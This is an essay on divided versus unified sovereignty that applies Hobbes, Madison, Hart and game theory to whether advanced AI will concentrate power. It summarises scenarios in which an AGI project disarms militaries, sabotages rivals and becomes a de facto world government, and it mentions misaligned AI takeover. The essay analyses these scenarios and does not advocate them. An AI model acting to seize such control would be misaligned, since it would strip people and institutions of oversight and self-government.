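International relations scholars usually assume that political bodies live either under a common government (hierarchy) or under none (anarchy). Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, argued in "The Philadelphian System" (1995) that the United States between 1787 and 1861 was neither. The states had given up separate foreign policies and could not lawfully make war on each other, but the federal government could not simply command them. Its standing army was small, and much of the country's armed force was in citizen militias that the states trained and whose officers they appointed. Deudney calls this kind of order "negarchy," in which the members bind one another so that none can dominate the others or has to protect itself alone.

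On Deudney's account, the founders feared both that a strong center might become a despotism and that thirteen independent states might become another Europe, with standing armies and frequent wars. Hobbes treated these as the only alternatives and chose the first. Deudney argues that the founders built an alternative to both, which held for about seventy years before the Civil War. Other unions have fared very differently. The American union also restrained only those who had a share in it, and the nearly one-fifth of the population who were enslaved in 1790 had none.

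### How limits can hold without an umpire

Deudney describes an order in which members restrain each other, but he leaves open why any of them would take risks for the others. The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens can police a ruler only if enough of them act together, and the ruler will respect limits only if it is in his interest.

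In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, a ruler governs two groups, A and B, which could be provinces, parties or churches. The ruler can respect everyone's rights or take something from B.

| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects the limits | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler encroaches on B and nobody resists | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| The ruler encroaches and only B resists | 3 | 8 | 4 |
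| The ruler encroaches and only A resists | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| The ruler encroaches and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When B is the target, A does better by staying out, whatever B does, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. B can work this out, so it gives in and gets 5 rather than resisting alone and getting 4. The ruler gets 3 instead of the 2 he would get by respecting the limits. If this happens only once, the limits fail, even though the two groups together could have beaten him.

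Suppose the ruler can try it every year, with no known last year, and is as likely to pick on A as on B. If the groups never help each other, A gets 8 in half of the years and 5 in the rest, an average of 6.5. If the ruler expects them to stand together, he leaves both alone, because he would get 0 by trying and 2 by not trying, and A gets 8 every year. Helping B this year leaves A with 1 less now but keeps its average 1.5 higher in each later year. A therefore gains by helping unless it values each year at less than 40% of the one before.

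This works only if A expects B to help in return, and to stop helping if A stays out. If B would help regardless, A could stay home and be just as safe. If B would never help, A would lose 1 by helping and get nothing in return. B's threat to stay out next time is believable because a group that isn't under attack prefers to stay out of any single quarrel.

The bargain gets worse for a group that expects to be the ruler's favorite. If A thinks it would be the target only one year in ten, the average loss it avoids falls to 0.3 a year, and helping is worthwhile only if A counts each year as worth at least 77% of the one before. If A is certain that the ruler will never target it, helping is never worthwhile. A clever ruler will therefore promise A immunity. A has reason to doubt that promise, because once B was beaten the ruler would be like Myerson's leader, who no longer needs the people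 who helped him win.

The game also has a worse solution. If A and B each expect the other to submit, both are right to submit, and this can go on indefinitely. Weingast stresses that differences among citizens make it hard for them to reach the better solution on their own. A written constitution can help, without changing any of the numbers in the table, because it specifies in advance which acts both groups should treat as encroachments. Suppose the ruler closes B's newspapers and says that they were stirring up rebellion. A may dislike those newspapers and half believe him. But if the constitution bans censorship, A doesn't have to decide whether B deserved it. A knows that the ruler has crossed the line, and knows that B expects A to know. Precise rules do this better than vague ones, because it is easier to agree that an election is a year late than that a tax is not "reasonable."

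In Hart's account, officials share a rule about what counts as law. The game also suggests why it might be in their interest to keep to that rule, which Hart's account leaves unexplained.

The same tools can also be used to argue that sovereignty can be divided. Morrison, in *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, replies to Hart by defining the sovereign as the source of signals that a population has settled on by convention. For much of history people coordinated on one person's word, but if sovereignty rests on convention, they could coordinate just as well on a text that gives different bodies the last word on different subjects. Morrison's definition therefore keeps the word "sovereign" usable without reviving Bodin's claim that there can be only one.

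### Emergencies and disputes about limits

Hobbesians have a good reply, which is to ask who decides in an emergency. If an enemy army crosses the border, someone must act before the assembly can meet. Whoever may declare an emergency and say what it requires can set aside everyone else's powers. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign by this power, as whoever decides on the exception.

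A constitution can divide even emergency power. In Rome the Senate called for a dictator, a consul named him, and his office lapsed after six months at most. By Bodin's own test, he held the power only on loan. This arrangement fails if the dictator refuses to give the power back. Guyer warns that in any divided government, a president or king who controls the means of force could make himself supreme in fact, even if the legislature objects. Madison's defense of divided power assumed that emergencies would be rare, so it offers little reassurance for a country in a permanent one. As Bednar explains, he argued in Federalist 45 that the national government would matter most in war and the states in peace, and that peace would be much more common.

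The other Hobbesian question is who decides when two bodies disagree about their own limits. In the 1950s, South Africa's government wanted to take mixed-race voters in the Cape off the common electoral roll, which the constitution allowed only with a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. Parliament passed the law without that vote, and the courts struck it down. As Hart recounts in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Parliament then created a special court to overrule the judges, and the judges declared that court invalid too. Each side was following its own view of the rule of recognition. Hart writes that the two could have gone back and forth forever if the government had not given up on this method.

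In 1955 the South African government then enlarged the Senate and filled it with supporters, which gave it the two-thirds vote, and added judges to the highest court. The law passed in 1956 and the court upheld it. The deadlock ended when one side gained control of the other bodies, which is close to what Hobbes would have predicted. The outcome also fits the resistance game, because the voters who lost their rights had few means of resisting, and most white voters, who were not the target, did not come to their aid.

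Hart admits that rules do not settle every question. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he says that when courts settle a new question about the most basic constitutional rules, they may have no prior authority to do so. They get it afterward if people accept the decision, and "all that succeeds is success." He denies that this makes the judges sovereign. He compares them to a cricket scorer, whose ruling is final but can still be wrong, and who would no longer be scoring cricket if they ignored the scoring rule altogether. The comparison works well while everyone wants to keep the shared system going, but it is less reassuring when one party would rather control it.

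But a single sovereign has the same problem. Hobbes admitted that people may dispute a succession. Someone then has to apply the rule that identifies the king, and the king cannot do it because people disagree about who he is. No state, united or divided, has an umpire above it to make it obey its own law. *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* observes that it is hardly easier to prove that a state follows its domestic law because of legal constraint than to prove this for international law.

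Guyer suggests that making one branch supreme, at least on specified issues, may be the only alternative to anarchy. A defender of divided sovereignty can accept that, since each body is meant to have final authority on specified issues. The Hobbesian reply therefore does not prove that sovereignty must be undivided, but it is largely right as a warning, because every divided constitution leaves some questions open. If one of them comes up when the stakes are high enough, the answer will depend on who can make the others comply.

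### What the rebuttal relies on

Each body needs its own means of resistance that the ruler can't take away. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) notes that in a federation, subnational officials owe their positions to local politics. A governor elected by local voters can refuse an order and keep the job, which a governor appointed by the president probably can't do. Independent revenue matters as much, because a province that lives on grants from the center may have to give in as soon as the grants stop. In the game, a group without means of its own is no use as an ally, so a ruler who takes over B's police and budget also weakens A.

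The groups also need a shared view of what counts as encroachment, and a patient ruler can exploit any vagueness. Suppose he takes 0.5 from B each year instead of 3 at once, and resistance can only reverse the latest step. Each group would lose 1 by fighting to recover 0.5, so no single step is worth fighting over, and after six years B is still down to 5. The groups can prevent this only by treating the first small step as if it were the whole loss, which is hard when half of them think the step was harmless. Party loyalty makes it harder still, because people tend to find an encroachment less obvious when their own side is responsible.

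Finally, the groups need time to react. In Federalist 46, Madison found it absurd that the states would sit and watch while a hostile national government built up its army over many years. He expected them to see it coming, write to each other and call out the militia. That was plausible when letters and armies moved no faster than a horse. If a ruler can freeze B's accounts and arrest its leaders in one night, the last row of the table is no longer available, and A must choose between resisting alone and giving in. Advanced AI might make this easier by letting a ruler act faster or with fewer willing helpers.

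## The view that advanced AI favors a single holder of power

People who expect advanced AI to concentrate power doubt that anyone would get the years of warning that Madison counted on. They think the first project to build advanced AI could turn a small lead into dominance before its rivals could organize a response. Some also think a single authority would be desirable, because nothing else could reliably stop the use of the most destructive technologies. The forecast and the recommendation rest on different premises, and either could be right without the other.

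### From the first project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets out the forecast. Its term is AGI, for artificial general intelligence, which means roughly the same as advanced AI. With the assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment works, so designers can make an AI system obey whomever they choose.
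2. The first project to build AGI has to choose. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would rule on anything the AI's written constitution left unclear and could also change that constitution.
3. The board therefore controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds.
4. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, those later systems soon include superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
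5. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it quickly.
6. From then on the project decides what happens to everyone else, which makes it a de facto world government.

At step 5, Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99% of the economy, raising its own army, disarming other militaries without bloodshed and sabotaging rival AI projects. It calls this speculative. At step 6, the project might hand power back, for example by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders. But the project would decide whether to do so, which means it would already be the single holder of power.

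Steps 4 and 5 depend on how fast technology would advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. The paper argues that once AI does as much thinking as people do, total research effort will grow far faster, probably fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

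The paper also uses a toy model to explain how a small lead could widen. Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating curve, with size e^(t²) at time t, and one is a single unit of time ahead. The leader is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 2.7 times at the start, 20 times after one unit and nearly 150 times after two. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at 2.7. The follower is always one unit of time behind, but after two units the leader may be large enough to stop it from growing further.

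This result depends on growth continuing to accelerate and on the follower copying nothing from the leader. If both economies stopped growing at the same limit, the follower would reach it one unit of time later and the gap would close. A lead of a few months, roughly what American laboratories have over Chinese ones, could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all.

Forethought thinks that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and that the outcome would depend on how fast it is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. It doesn't claim to know any of these, but says the evidence can't rule out an extreme case. It also lists other possibilities: bottlenecks slow progress and competitors catch up, misaligned AI takes over, or the world coordinates a sensible response. It calls the note a work in progress and gives no probability for a world government.

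### Why a company is the least likely winner

Forethought considers a private company less likely to become the single holder of power than a government or a group of governments. A company's own government starts with far more military and police power. It can monitor the company and seize it, or threaten to, once it's clear how powerful the company is becoming. Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was a mild example, in a dispute with much lower stakes.

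A national project has no such government above it, so any check has to come from abroad. Other countries could threaten to go to war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they got access to the model. An alliance of governments would share control most widely among its members, but it would also be the hardest project for outsiders to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers an alliance, mainly because its members could restrain each other.

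The reasoning about companies assumes that the government notices in time and can still act. If it didn't notice or couldn't act, Forethought thinks the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them or start ignoring them. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders would be running the world.

### Bostrom's case for one authority

Nick Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea than a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it partly by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic whose citizens elected its leaders and pursued their own aims, a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise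 left people alone, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

All of these could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to, such as arms races or a destructive rush to claim resources in space. Bostrom also worries that one state or small group might get a decisive technology first and use it to harm or rob everyone else. He points out that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

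The main drawback is that people could not escape a bad singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, people can leave, rivals may overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Under a single world power, none of these remedies would exist. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever.

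Nick Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Part of his evidence is the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weaker than it looks, because the number of sovereign states has risen sharply since 1945 as empires broke up, and most international bodies can't tax anyone or command an army.

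A more specific reason for wanting one authority is that some technologies may be too dangerous for a divided world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful and some harmful, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invented it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. They could threaten terrible punishments, but some people would not be deterred, about 8,000 worldwide if they were one in a million.

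Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world is organized very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sees little hope of changing everyone's motives, so he thinks a general solution would need much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance.

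In Bostrom's most extreme example of policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. But policing inside each country would not stop two governments from attacking each other if a new weapon gave each a reason to strike first. Nor would it help if one country refused to police its own people and a single person there could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom thinks the world needs a body that can make states comply in these cases.

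He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also takes no position on whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

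### How far this is Hobbes's argument

Both arguments resemble the one in *Leviathan*, that people without a common power end up at war and need a single ruler, but their premises differ.

| | Hobbes | Forethought's forecast | Bostrom's vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|---|
| How equal are the parties? | Roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest | Very unequal once one project has superintelligence | Dangerously equal, since a few people can destroy a city |
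| Why do they fight? | For gain, safety and reputation | The leader wants to block rivals, and rivals want to stop the leader | Some people want destruction, and states may gain by striking first |
| Where does the single power come from? | People agree to create it, or submit to a conqueror | The leader's advantage | States agree to it, or one superpower becomes dominant |
| What does it need? | The right to rule and the strength to enforce it | Effective control | Effective control over the worst dangers |

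In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that even the strongest man isn't safe, because weaker men can kill him by stealth or by joining together. In his view, nobody can win alone, so people have to create a ruler. Forethought's forecast, by contrast, requires that no alliance of the weak could beat the leader.

Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because anyone could kill anyone else. Bostrom extends this equality to a world where anyone can destroy a city, so no project is safe. Forethought describes nearly the reverse, a world where one project has a decisive advantage and nobody else can threaten it. One situation could still lead to the other. A leading project might use its advantage to stop dangerous technology from spreading, or it might invent weapons that others later copy.

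Hobbes thought states did not need a ruler above them. He described kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but said their rivalry protected their subjects' work and so caused less misery than war between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) credits him with the first argument that a world state is unnecessary. But in 1713 the French writer Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended Hobbes's reasoning about individuals to states and proposed a permanent European federation that would settle disputes and make war on any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan rational but said that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent.

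Hobbes argued for a sovereign in each state but not over the whole world, because a king who arms against his neighbors may still protect his own farmers. A technology of the kind Bostrom fears would remove that reason, since a king can't protect his farmers from a pandemic that someone releases abroad. A follower of Hobbes who accepted the vulnerable world hypothesis should probably want a global sovereign, at least for those dangers.

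Immanuel Kant objected to a single world monarchy because he thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed freedom before collapsing into anarchy. AI might weaken the first objection by helping a central government see and administer more. For the same reason, it would make the despotism worse and perhaps delay its collapse.

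### Control without the right to rule

Forethought's forecast is of a de facto world government, which needs only effective control. Bostrom also defines a singleton by its ability rather than its right to govern. In his discussion of the vulnerable world, he says that one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be enough, even if some of its means were not fully legitimate.

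In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that victory alone gives a conqueror no right to rule. The right comes from the defeated, when they promise to obey in return for their lives and physical liberty. Prisoners in chains have promised nothing and may justly escape or kill their captor. On this view, an AI project that had disarmed the world would not yet be sovereign. But Hobbes accepts promises that people make out of fear, so the project might soon get the promises it needs.

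A singleton in the form of a democratic world republic would also need final authority. Its elections could decide who rules only if the losers, including those with weapons, accepted the winners' right to govern. Likewise, inspectors from a treaty body without its own army could enter a laboratory only if the host country recognized their right to do so.

### Is the project one actor?

A single project may not amount to a single holder of power. Its board members may want different things. The project also depends on engineers who can leave and suppliers who can stop delivering, until AI can do their work. Forethought's concern that a chief executive could outwit the board is another reason to doubt that the project would act as one. Hobbes's motive for striking first also applies inside the project, since each member might fear that another would secretly make the AI obey only him.

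The AI also needs a rule for deciding what counts as an instruction from the board, much as judges and officials use Hart's rule of recognition to decide what counts as law. The AI's rule could require two separate bodies to approve any use of force. If the AI reliably followed it, neither body could turn the AI against the other.

The weak point is the power to amend the AI's constitution. A board that could do this alone would be like Bodin's lawmaker, whose power includes all the others. If amendments also needed both bodies to agree, power inside the project would really be divided. The six steps may therefore lead to one organization that rules the world, but they don't show that one person or body must rule the organization.

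### Would others see the lead coming?

The first atomic bomb is an imperfect test of step 5. The United States built it in secret, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the project and tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Bostrom notes that even without spies the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two. During those four years the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and it did not become a world government. This is some evidence that rivals find out about secret projects, and that the holder of a large lead may not try to rule everyone. But a few bombs gave the United States much less than a decisive strategic advantage, and they did not help it build better bombs the way AI might help build better AI.

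A much faster race could leave less time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the US would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. Some preparations might also be easy to hide. The paper estimates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

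Even rivals who saw the danger would have to act while they still had leverage. A country that makes essential chip parts loses its leverage once the project can make its own. Each country might also prefer to let another take the risk of resisting, as in the game with the ruler and two groups.

Early warning could make matters worse. Forethought expects that countries outside the project might steal its models, cut corners on safety in their own AI work or launch military strikes if they thought a world government was coming. These reactions could prevent a world government from forming, but perhaps by starting a war.

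### How much must a single enforcer control?

Bostrom's argument is compatible with divided sovereignty. The policing he has in mind would target only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global body would need to settle only disputes that could end in devastation. A world body could do that with final authority over a short list of weapons, while states kept final authority over everything else. This arrangement would be much like Madison's national government with its listed powers.

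Some dangers could be controlled with even less central power. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult to produce. Partly because of treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although no world authority exists to stop the rest. Such controls work when a technology depends on something that is hard to make or obtain, but they would do little against a bomb that could be made from glass, metal and a battery.

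Enforcing even a short list of forbidden acts can require a lot of power. Bostrom's camera tags would have to monitor everyone to catch the rare person building a weapon at home. He compares a state that refused to take the necessary precautions, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The world body would therefore have to override constitutions on a matter that many states regard as their own. Somebody would also have to decide which dangers belong on the list, and Hobbes expected this kind of quarrel whenever two authorities divided up the matters they governed. An enforcer strong enough to disarm any state could probably add to the list without the states' consent.

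As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests dividing control over the surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before it could operate, and each official would see only the information he needed. Bostrom thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice. Dividing control could slow the system down, and he says some threats might allow only hours or days for a response.

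## The view that power can stay divided under advanced AI

Sharing control slows decisions, but many people think the delay is worthwhile or unavoidable. Some argue power ought to stay divided because no single holder could be trusted with it. Others predict it will stay divided because even a very capable AI system has to work through armies, companies and ministries that change slowly. The moral argument could be right even if the prediction is wrong.

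### A balance between two extremes

Dean Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which started a blog in August 2026. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) gives his own views rather than the company's. It begins with James Madison's question in Federalist 48, whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop people who want more power. Ball thinks they are not, because people can keep voting, and have a document that says they are free, while losing any real say.

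Ball worries that AI may end governments' dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He wants a world in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest, even though some will be much bigger than others, so he doesn't conclude that power should be scattered as widely as possible. He says the American founders took their picture of balance from Newton's astronomy, and a solar system is similarly unequal, with moons orbiting planets and planets orbiting a sun.

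This excludes a world where any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, and one where one or a few companies control the economy. Ball accepts only narrow collective action against a "small but serious category of risks." He wants high-stakes AI actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organization, but he also wants people to stay free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles conflict somewhat.

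Ball describes the balance he wants but hasn't yet explained what would maintain it. Madison could point to state militias and officials with their own voters. If AI takes away ordinary people's leverage, as Ball fears, something has to replace it. Somebody also has to decide which risks belong in the small category, and an authority that can trace dangerous uses of AI could probably trace harmless ones too.

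A point in Ball's favor is that written limits can help even though they don't enforce themselves. In Weingast's resistance game, separate groups can use a written rule to decide when to act together. Suppose a constitution required two independent bodies to approve any use of armed AI systems against citizens. If a president acted with only one approval, everyone would know he had broken the rule. They would still need a way to resist him, so the constitution would also have to leave courts, states or other bodies with resources he couldn't switch off.

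### The danger of a well-meaning ruler

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single AI project with a decisive strategic advantage to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring can give its holder power over everyone else, and several wise characters refuse to take it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but Cotton-Barratt allows that such a project might be inevitable or even the best option available.

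Part of the argument is that gathering enough power to take over the world is wrong whatever the holder plans to do with it, because everyone else would then live at the holder's mercy, as a slave does even under a kind master. A coalition of countries would be better than one company, but it would still need its citizens' agreement, which would be hard to get during a fast intelligence explosion.

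The rest of the argument is that power can make the person who has it worse. Most people have both generous and selfish desires, and others reward them for behaving well and punish them for behaving badly. Since people can partly see through each other, becoming a somewhat better person is often easier than hiding bad motives. Someone with overwhelming power no longer faces these pressures, and subordinates may stop bringing bad news. People willing to do unethical things are also more likely to get that much power, and they may then find excuses for what they did. So a project that starts with good intentions may not keep them.

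Cotton-Barratt thinks having several AI projects instead of one would remove much of the danger of concentrated power. The projects would have to compete for customers, so the rest of the world would get capable AI at competitive prices. Buyers could demand evidence that the systems weren't secretly loyal to their developers, and if one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But the projects might collude, and even three of them would still be a lot of centralization.

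However, powerful people's dependence on each other has often done little for those with less power. Slaveholders in the early United States depended on each other's trade, votes and good opinion, but this didn't protect the people they enslaved. Three AI companies could likewise treat each other fairly and everyone else badly. Someone who accepts the One Ring argument should therefore want most people to have something the powerful need, which is much harder to achieve than having three companies instead of one.

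Another objection is that a reliably aligned AI system could hold the power, since it would behave well without others to check it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that dependence on others might then matter less, but doubts that anyone could be confident enough in the system's alignment.

### Why a better model might not bring control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that people have to turn a new method into products, learn to use them and then reorganize their work and laws around them, and that each of these steps takes time.

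In September 2025 they gave an example in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people could use a new model within hours, but few had changed what they did.

On this view, AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. A company with the best model still needs generals, regulators, hospital managers and customers to use it, and any of them can refuse or set terms. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* similarly argued that having the best model on a laboratory's server doesn't settle the contest, because getting it into use in an army, a government or a company involves so much friction.

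The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, thinks this will stop being true. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years. The resulting models would be so capable that today's judgments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

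Slow adoption may also give less protection than it seems to. One army using AI might be enough for a group to seize power, even if many hospitals and law firms hadn't adopted it. The Pentagon was already using Claude before its dispute with Anthropic.

### What 2026 has tested

The economic prediction has held up so far. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) rejects much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Thompson pointed in May to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. In November, Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." But calm in 2026 is weak evidence about who is right, because someone who expects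 a sudden jump once AI can improve itself would also expect little disruption before then.

Their prediction about forecasting looks more doubtful. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They said the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills could help someone concentrate power, since slow institutions would be less able to restrain a project that could foresee its rivals' moves and talk people out of resisting.

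AI has now roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in May, AI systems matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions generated from data series. One system has since overtaken them on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgment about one-off events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that the very best people were still slightly ahead and expected AI to catch up with them in about six months. But a few top human forecasters had said they were no longer confident they could beat AI.

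If AI only matches trained teams at forecasting, the prediction that it won't move clearly ahead of them still stands. But superforecasters still led AI systems in 2025, so the gap closed quickly, and AI could soon be clearly ahead. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become only slightly better than people, because chance decides so much of what we want to predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander expects further gains of a normal size but no miracles. Neither describes an AI system that can work out every rival's plans. Persuasion is harder to test than forecasting, since someone has to decide what a person's own interests are.

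Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in September 2025 that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That claim now looks too strong, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. But this doesn't mean AI can overcome the outside obstacles they describe. Narayanan was still defending the thesis in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

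### Resilience instead of a single chokepoint

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganizing a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their answer is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

The alternative is to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. But AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium or plutonium, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow the best closed ones within months. To stop the spread, a government would need to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit access even to models that companies run on their own servers. Those powers would give it substantial control over what people can build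 and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan see the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as an early example of such control.

People who hold this view prefer to follow the example of computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who knew their own systems better and fixed many of the flaws first. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

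The comparison with software has limits, because people can't patch their bodies overnight against a new virus. Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during the transition, and that restricting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run. But they warn that one discovery that makes models cheaper to train could defeat the restrictions, and if a government had relied mainly on them, the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared.

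They also argue that governments have neglected resilience because it needs many decision-makers to cooperate, and the US government has accumulated so many veto points that it coordinates them badly. A president, by contrast, can restrict an AI company with a single order. Too many checks on ordinary policymaking can therefore push a country toward emergency powers, which is an awkward conclusion for people who favor divided power.

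### How overlapping authorities can share a resource

Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "polycentric governance" for the cooperation they want. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used "polycentric" to describe a metropolitan area with many formally independent centers of decision-making. Reformers saw wasteful duplication in such areas and wanted a single government for each. Ostrom and his colleagues thought that separate bodies could compete, make contracts and settle disputes, and that different services worked best at different scales.

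His wife, Elinor Ostrom, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, studied a case of this in the West Basin, a groundwater basin under the Los Angeles coast. In the 1940s, cities, water companies and oil companies were pumping out much more water than nature replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Each user got the full benefit of the water it pumped but bore only a small part of the damage.

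Several bodies managed the basin, with no single authority in charge. The users formed an association to share information, and some of them went to court. During the case, the main users negotiated a cut in pumping that would take effect only once the holders of most of the water rights had signed, so nobody had to cut back alone. An official watermaster reported how much each user pumped. One public district imported water, another taxed pumping to pay for refilling the basin, and the county flood control district injected fresh water through a line of wells to keep the sea out.

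As a Hobbesian would point out, a California court could punish anyone who broke the agreement. The users worked out most of the terms themselves, and the court then made them binding. AI developers in rival countries have no common court to make an agreement binding or punish those who break it.

Users of the West Basin also had time to learn. Seawater spread slowly, they could measure it, and the injection wells could hold it back. A user that cheated took some extra water but couldn't quickly destroy the basin. Polycentric governance works much less well when one participant's first serious mistake could kill millions of people.

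### Racing, safety and the spread of dangerous tools

When there are many developers, a failure by any one of them can cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If competition makes all 20 careless enough to double their individual risk, the total rises to about 33%.

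Competition could weaken safety standards because a developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Cotton-Barratt accepts that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful AI among several parties as a check on each of them, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. Critics of racing would expect the team's removal, but the report doesn't show that competition caused it.

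One reply is that a careless competitor can also lose a race. RAND, a policy research organization, counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries and suggests that it may become critical to success. This gives a developer a reason to be careful when it bears the losses from its own accidents, for example because customers leave, but the incentive is weak when most of the harm falls on strangers, as it would in a pandemic.

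Some plans would merge the West's advanced AI work into one project, but this may not end the race. The project would still have Chinese rivals, and its leaders might cut corners to stay ahead of them. Only a worldwide project or an enforceable agreement would remove that pressure. Davidson and Hadshar, who compare one Western project with several, deny that centralization is inevitable and think the question has had too little analysis for its importance.

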